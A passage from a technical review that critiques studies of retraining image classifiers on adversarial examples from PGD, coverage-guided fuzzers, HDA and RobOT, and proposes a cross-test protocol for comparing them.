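The original network scores about 0% on the empirical measure, because the test consists of its own mistakes, but it may be almost perfect by the first definition. Around random SVHN seeds, the average logarithm of the misclassified share was −53, so a typical ball contains practically no errors if we sample it evenly. The empirical score therefore measures how many known mistakes retraining has corrected and doesn't estimate how often the network will be right.

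As defined, the empirical version also samples pictures by density and then weights each one by density, which would count density twice. For example, two regions with 80% and 20% of the inputs would get 94% and 6% of the weight.

### Retraining on MNIST and SVHN

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned networks on 500, 5,000 or 50,000 test cases from each method. The results for 5,000 were:

| Test cases from | SVHN: test accuracy | SVHN: empirical robustness | MNIST: test accuracy | MNIST: empirical robustness |
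|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.4% | 72.9% | 97.1% | 84.1% |
| Coverage-guided | 85.7% | 38.6% | 98.8% | 48.9% |
| OODA (VAE filter) | 80.2% | 16.2% | 97.9% | 45.7% |
| FODA (latent sampling) | 82.3% | 20.6% | 97.4% | 47.3% |
| HDA | 88.7% | 86.9% | 98.4% | 96.7% |

Retraining with HDA gives the highest robustness on both datasets and the highest accuracy on SVHN. On MNIST, the coverage-guided tester keeps slightly more accuracy at all three sizes. Huang and colleagues say HDA loses little accuracy because its AEs have a small margin, so correcting them takes only a minor adjustment to the network. The three-pixel example supports this, but it also shows that such an adjustment can leave stronger AEs uncorrected.

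The robustness scores can't show whether that happened, because Huang and colleagues built the test AEs using HDA's criteria for likely inputs, with seeds from dense regions of the data and small changes. HDA's training examples therefore resemble the test AEs more than the other methods' examples do. The table also lacks results from a strong independent attack on the retrained networks. Huang and colleagues ran AutoAttack in another experiment, but those results don't show how well these fine-tuned networks would resist it.

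Seed selection gives HDA an advantage at 5,000 test cases, which come from 1,000 seeds. This advantage disappears at 50,000 test cases, where the methods use all 10,000 validation pictures as seeds. HDA still leads PGD on SVHN by 91.3% to 70.1%, so its lead doesn't come from seed selection alone. But the robustness test uses new AEs around the same 10,000 pictures. Because the network has already trained on altered versions of these pictures, the result doesn't show how well the repair works on new pictures.

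PGD's result with ten times as many AEs suggests a problem with the fine-tuning. The model's robustness on SVHN fell from 72.9% to 70.1% and its test accuracy from 81.4% to 63.8%, while its training accuracy rose from 92.8% to 94.0%. The 30-point gap between training and test accuracy is a sign of overfitting. In the next experiment, full adversarial training with PGD lowered test accuracy far less on the same dataset.

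The coverage-guided tester found AEs from almost none of the random MNIST seeds, so most of its 5,000 test cases were probably noisy pictures that the network already classified correctly. Training on those would lower accuracy only slightly and correct few mistakes. Some of the pictures from OODA and FODA no longer show the seed's digit, and training on them with the old label would teach the network to misclassify them.

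The published uncertainties look too small. Huang and colleagues report robustness on MNIST with 500 test cases as 89.67% ± 0.03% for HDA and 46.27% ± 0.02% for PGD, with a t-value of 3,806. On 10,000 adversarial examples, 0.02 percentage points is two images. Ten separately trained networks would almost certainly differ by more than that, so the p-values provide no useful information beyond the averages.

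### Each kind of retraining repairs its own failures

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, tested retrained networks on both kinds of failure, using eight networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They first generated 1,000 pictures per network with PGD and with DeepHunter, the coverage-guided fuzzer. Between 89% and 100% of PGD's pictures fooled the networks, compared with 62% to 94% of DeepHunter's, although DeepHunter altered its pictures much more. DeepHunter did better than PGD on only one network.

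They then retrained each network, once with coverage-guided examples and once by adversarial training with PGD. The table gives average results for the three MNIST networks and for the three SVHN networks. It includes only one CIFAR-10 network because the other failed to learn from the coverage-guided examples and ended up with accuracy no better than chance.

| Dataset | Retrained on | Accuracy: unaltered pictures | Accuracy: DeepHunter's pictures | Accuracy: under PGD |
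|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Nothing | 98.8% | 88.5% | 0% |
| | Coverage-guided | 98.7% | 90.5% | 0% |
| | PGD | 97.2% | 90.1% | 19.8% |
| SVHN | Nothing | 90.0% | 75.7% | 0% |
| | Coverage-guided | 93.3% | 81.7% | 0.4% |
| | PGD | 85.1% | 70.7% | 47.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Nothing | 91.8% | 59.1% | 0% |
| | Coverage-guided | 75.4% | 60.5% | 0.1% |
| | PGD | 86.7% | 57.5% | 36.6% |

After coverage-guided retraining, the networks had no defence against PGD. Retraining with PGD slightly lowered accuracy on DeepHunter's images for SVHN and CIFAR-10 but slightly raised it for MNIST. The MNIST result doesn't fit the paper's general conclusion that PGD training can't improve accuracy on coverage-guided inputs.

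The column for DeepHunter's pictures is a weak test of repair because the original MNIST networks already classified 88.5% of these pictures correctly, which left little room for improvement. In the first experiment, DeepHunter fooled the same networks with 84% to 93% of its pictures, so the retraining test must have used a different set.

PGD training also worked unusually badly on MNIST. Accuracy at a radius of 0.3 averaged 19.8%, while Mądry and colleagues' network kept about 90% at the same radius. The small size of the networks tested here may be the reason, since the smallest has only 3,246 parameters.

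### Why gradient-based retraining misses some failures

Yan and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the different changes the tools make. PGD adjusts pixel values, while DeepHunter can also rotate or blur a picture. Yang, Shi and colleagues tested this explanation in a replication that added satellite photographs, a larger network and FGSM. They split DeepHunter into two versions. One can change only contrast, brightness, individual pixels and noise, which they call differentiable changes. The other can only shift, scale, shear, rotate or blur the picture.

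The replication confirmed that gradient-based retraining lowers accuracy on DeepHunter's images (p = 0.024). If the type of change explained this drop, retraining should have helped more against the first version than the second, but the replication found no such difference. It concluded that the two families of methods find different defects even when they make the same kinds of change.

The size of the changes could also explain the result. Yang, Shi and colleagues limited PGD to 8/255 per pixel on SVHN, or about 0.03, whereas DeepHunter's default limit in the original study was 0.2. A brightness change of 0.1 is differentiable but far exceeds PGD's limit, beyond which adversarial training gives no assurance. Running the first version of DeepHunter within PGD's limit would separate the two explanations. If retraining with PGD still failed to repair the defects DeepHunter found, the claim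 that the two methods find different defects would be much stronger.

The replication also directly tests whether coverage helps select useful examples, which FuzzInsight did not do. Yang, Shi and colleagues applied DeepHunter's changes to part of the training data and kept the altered pictures that the current network misclassified and that raised coverage. They retrained the network, then repeated the process on the next part. In a second run, they kept only misclassified pictures that did not raise coverage. None of the 11 quality measures differed significantly between the resulting networks, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. This doesn't rule out a small benefit, but it gives developers no reason to prefer misclassified pictures that raise coverage.

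### Choosing which examples to train on

*RobOT* chooses examples by a quantity it calls first-order loss (FOL), which estimates how much further the loss could still rise inside the ball. For the L∞ norm,

FOL(x′) = r · Σᵢ |∇Lᵢ| − Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ) · ∇Lᵢ

where ∇Lᵢ is the gradient of the loss for pixel i. The first term is the largest rise that the gradient allows from the seed, and the second is the part already used. For the three-pixel classifier with −g as the loss, FOL is 0.35 at the seed, 0.21 after PGD's first step and 0 at the worst corner.

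RobOT's formula for the L2 norm omits the second term, leaving only r times the length of the gradient. On a linear classifier, this gives every picture in the ball the same value, including the worst one. The derivation limits the distance from x′ when it should limit the distance from the seed. FOL with the L2 norm needs the second term.

A picture's loss is near a peak when its FOL is low and still has room to rise when its FOL is high. RobOT tries both taking equal numbers of pictures from the two ends of the FOL range and sampling the whole range evenly. Averaged over each of four sets of test cases, these rules improved robustness by 30% to 85% more than DeepGini, which picks the pictures the network is least sure about.

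RobOT also builds a fuzzer around FOL and compares it with ADAPT, the coverage-guided tool that learns which neurons to target. In 20 minutes, ADAPT generated more test cases on average than the FOL fuzzer (17,864 to 13,667), but retraining on them gave lower robustness (34% to 51%).

Robustness here means accuracy on AEs from FGSM and PGD. This favours a method that selects examples by how well they maximise the loss, much as the test by Huang and colleagues favours HDA. RobOT partly checks for this by testing attack-retrained networks on inputs from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and ADAPT. These networks classified 72% to 80% of the inputs correctly on MNIST, depending on the tool, but only 14% to 19% on CIFAR-10.

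In RobOT, retraining on inputs from these three tools improved accuracy on attack AEs, whereas Yan and colleagues measured almost 0% accuracy under PGD. The three tools follow gradients, so their inputs may resemble attack AEs more than DeepHunter's do. RobOT also seems to test its networks on one stored set of AEs for each dataset. A network can learn to classify stored AEs correctly and still fail on new ones that PGD generates against it.

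### Retraining comparisons since 2025

Retraining usually lowers ordinary accuracy, but two recent papers report gains. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* added 1,000 pictures generated by its tool, ARGUS, to the training data. This raised test accuracy by almost 3% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on MNIST, while adding 1,000 ordinary pictures had no noticeable effect. *DILLEMA* (2025), which alters photographs with a diffusion model and a language model, reports a 20% improvement on the original ImageNet test suite after 90 further rounds of training. We would need to compare that with 90 further rounds on the original data alone to know whether the altered pictures caused the gain.

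These generators make larger and more natural changes than a norm ball allows, so their images may work as ordinary extra training data. But better accuracy on natural images doesn't show that the network resists attacks.

Other recent studies test networks on more than one kind of AE. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2026) retrained networks on attacks aimed at the concepts a network uses. These networks performed well on unseen PGD examples, though networks retrained on PGD did best. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) compared ways of choosing adversarial inputs for retraining. Its method usually gave the largest gains. Among the baselines, the white-box ones, including two based on neuron coverage, did better than the black-box ones. The study tested the networks on samples from the same generated datasets it used for retraining, so its results are weak evidence of robustness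 to other attacks.

*Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) compared its attack, RLAB, with an older attack, SimBA. A network retrained on RLAB's examples had an error rate of 7.8% under SimBA, while one retrained on SimBA's examples had an error rate of 88.6% under RLAB. The paper takes this as evidence that RLAB's examples make a network more robust. But RLAB may simply be the stronger attack and do more damage to any network. To separate these explanations, we would also need the error rates of the RLAB-trained network under RLAB and of an unretrained network under both attacks.

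### A cross-test for all the families

A full cross-test would retrain a separate copy of the network on each family's AEs and evaluate every copy in the same ways:

| Retrain on | Evaluate on |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Natural test pictures |
| Natural pictures only, for the same extra time | Fresh AEs from PGD |
| Randomly altered pictures | Fresh AEs from a coverage-guided tool |
| AEs from PGD | Fresh AEs from the VAE filter and a latent generator |
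| AEs from a coverage-guided tool | Fresh AEs from HDA |
| AEs from the VAE filter or a latent generator | AutoAttack |
| AEs from HDA | Natural pictures with fog, blur or other ordinary damage |

The seeds, radius, tuning and label checks can follow the protocol for comparing searches, again with several trained networks. Retraining adds four requirements:

1. Keep the evaluation seeds out of retraining, so that no network trains on an altered version of a test picture.
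2. Collect the same number of AEs from each method. Run a second version with equal computing time, since PGD can supply far more AEs per hour than HDA.
3. Retrain every copy for the same number of rounds. Try several mixtures of AEs and natural pictures for each method, because a poor mixture can ruin a copy, as probably happened to PGD on SVHN.
4. Generate the evaluation AEs against each retrained copy. Keep a stored set from the original network as well, to show how many of the old mistakes are gone.
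The tester can then plot natural accuracy against accuracy under each attack. Each method will probably do well against its own AEs, so the comparison should rest on the other evaluations. If HDA's examples protect a network against AutoAttack as well as PGD's do, and cost less natural accuracy, they are better training data. If the HDA-trained network fails under AutoAttack, its high score in the 2023 experiment came from learning to correct one kind of small change.

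The tester can measure global robustness in the same experiment by sampling evaluation seeds in proportion to how often such inputs occur in use, then applying random changes of the kind that users produce. The tester would estimate these frequencies without HDA's own density model, and would run AutoAttack to check whether an attacker could still cause errors.
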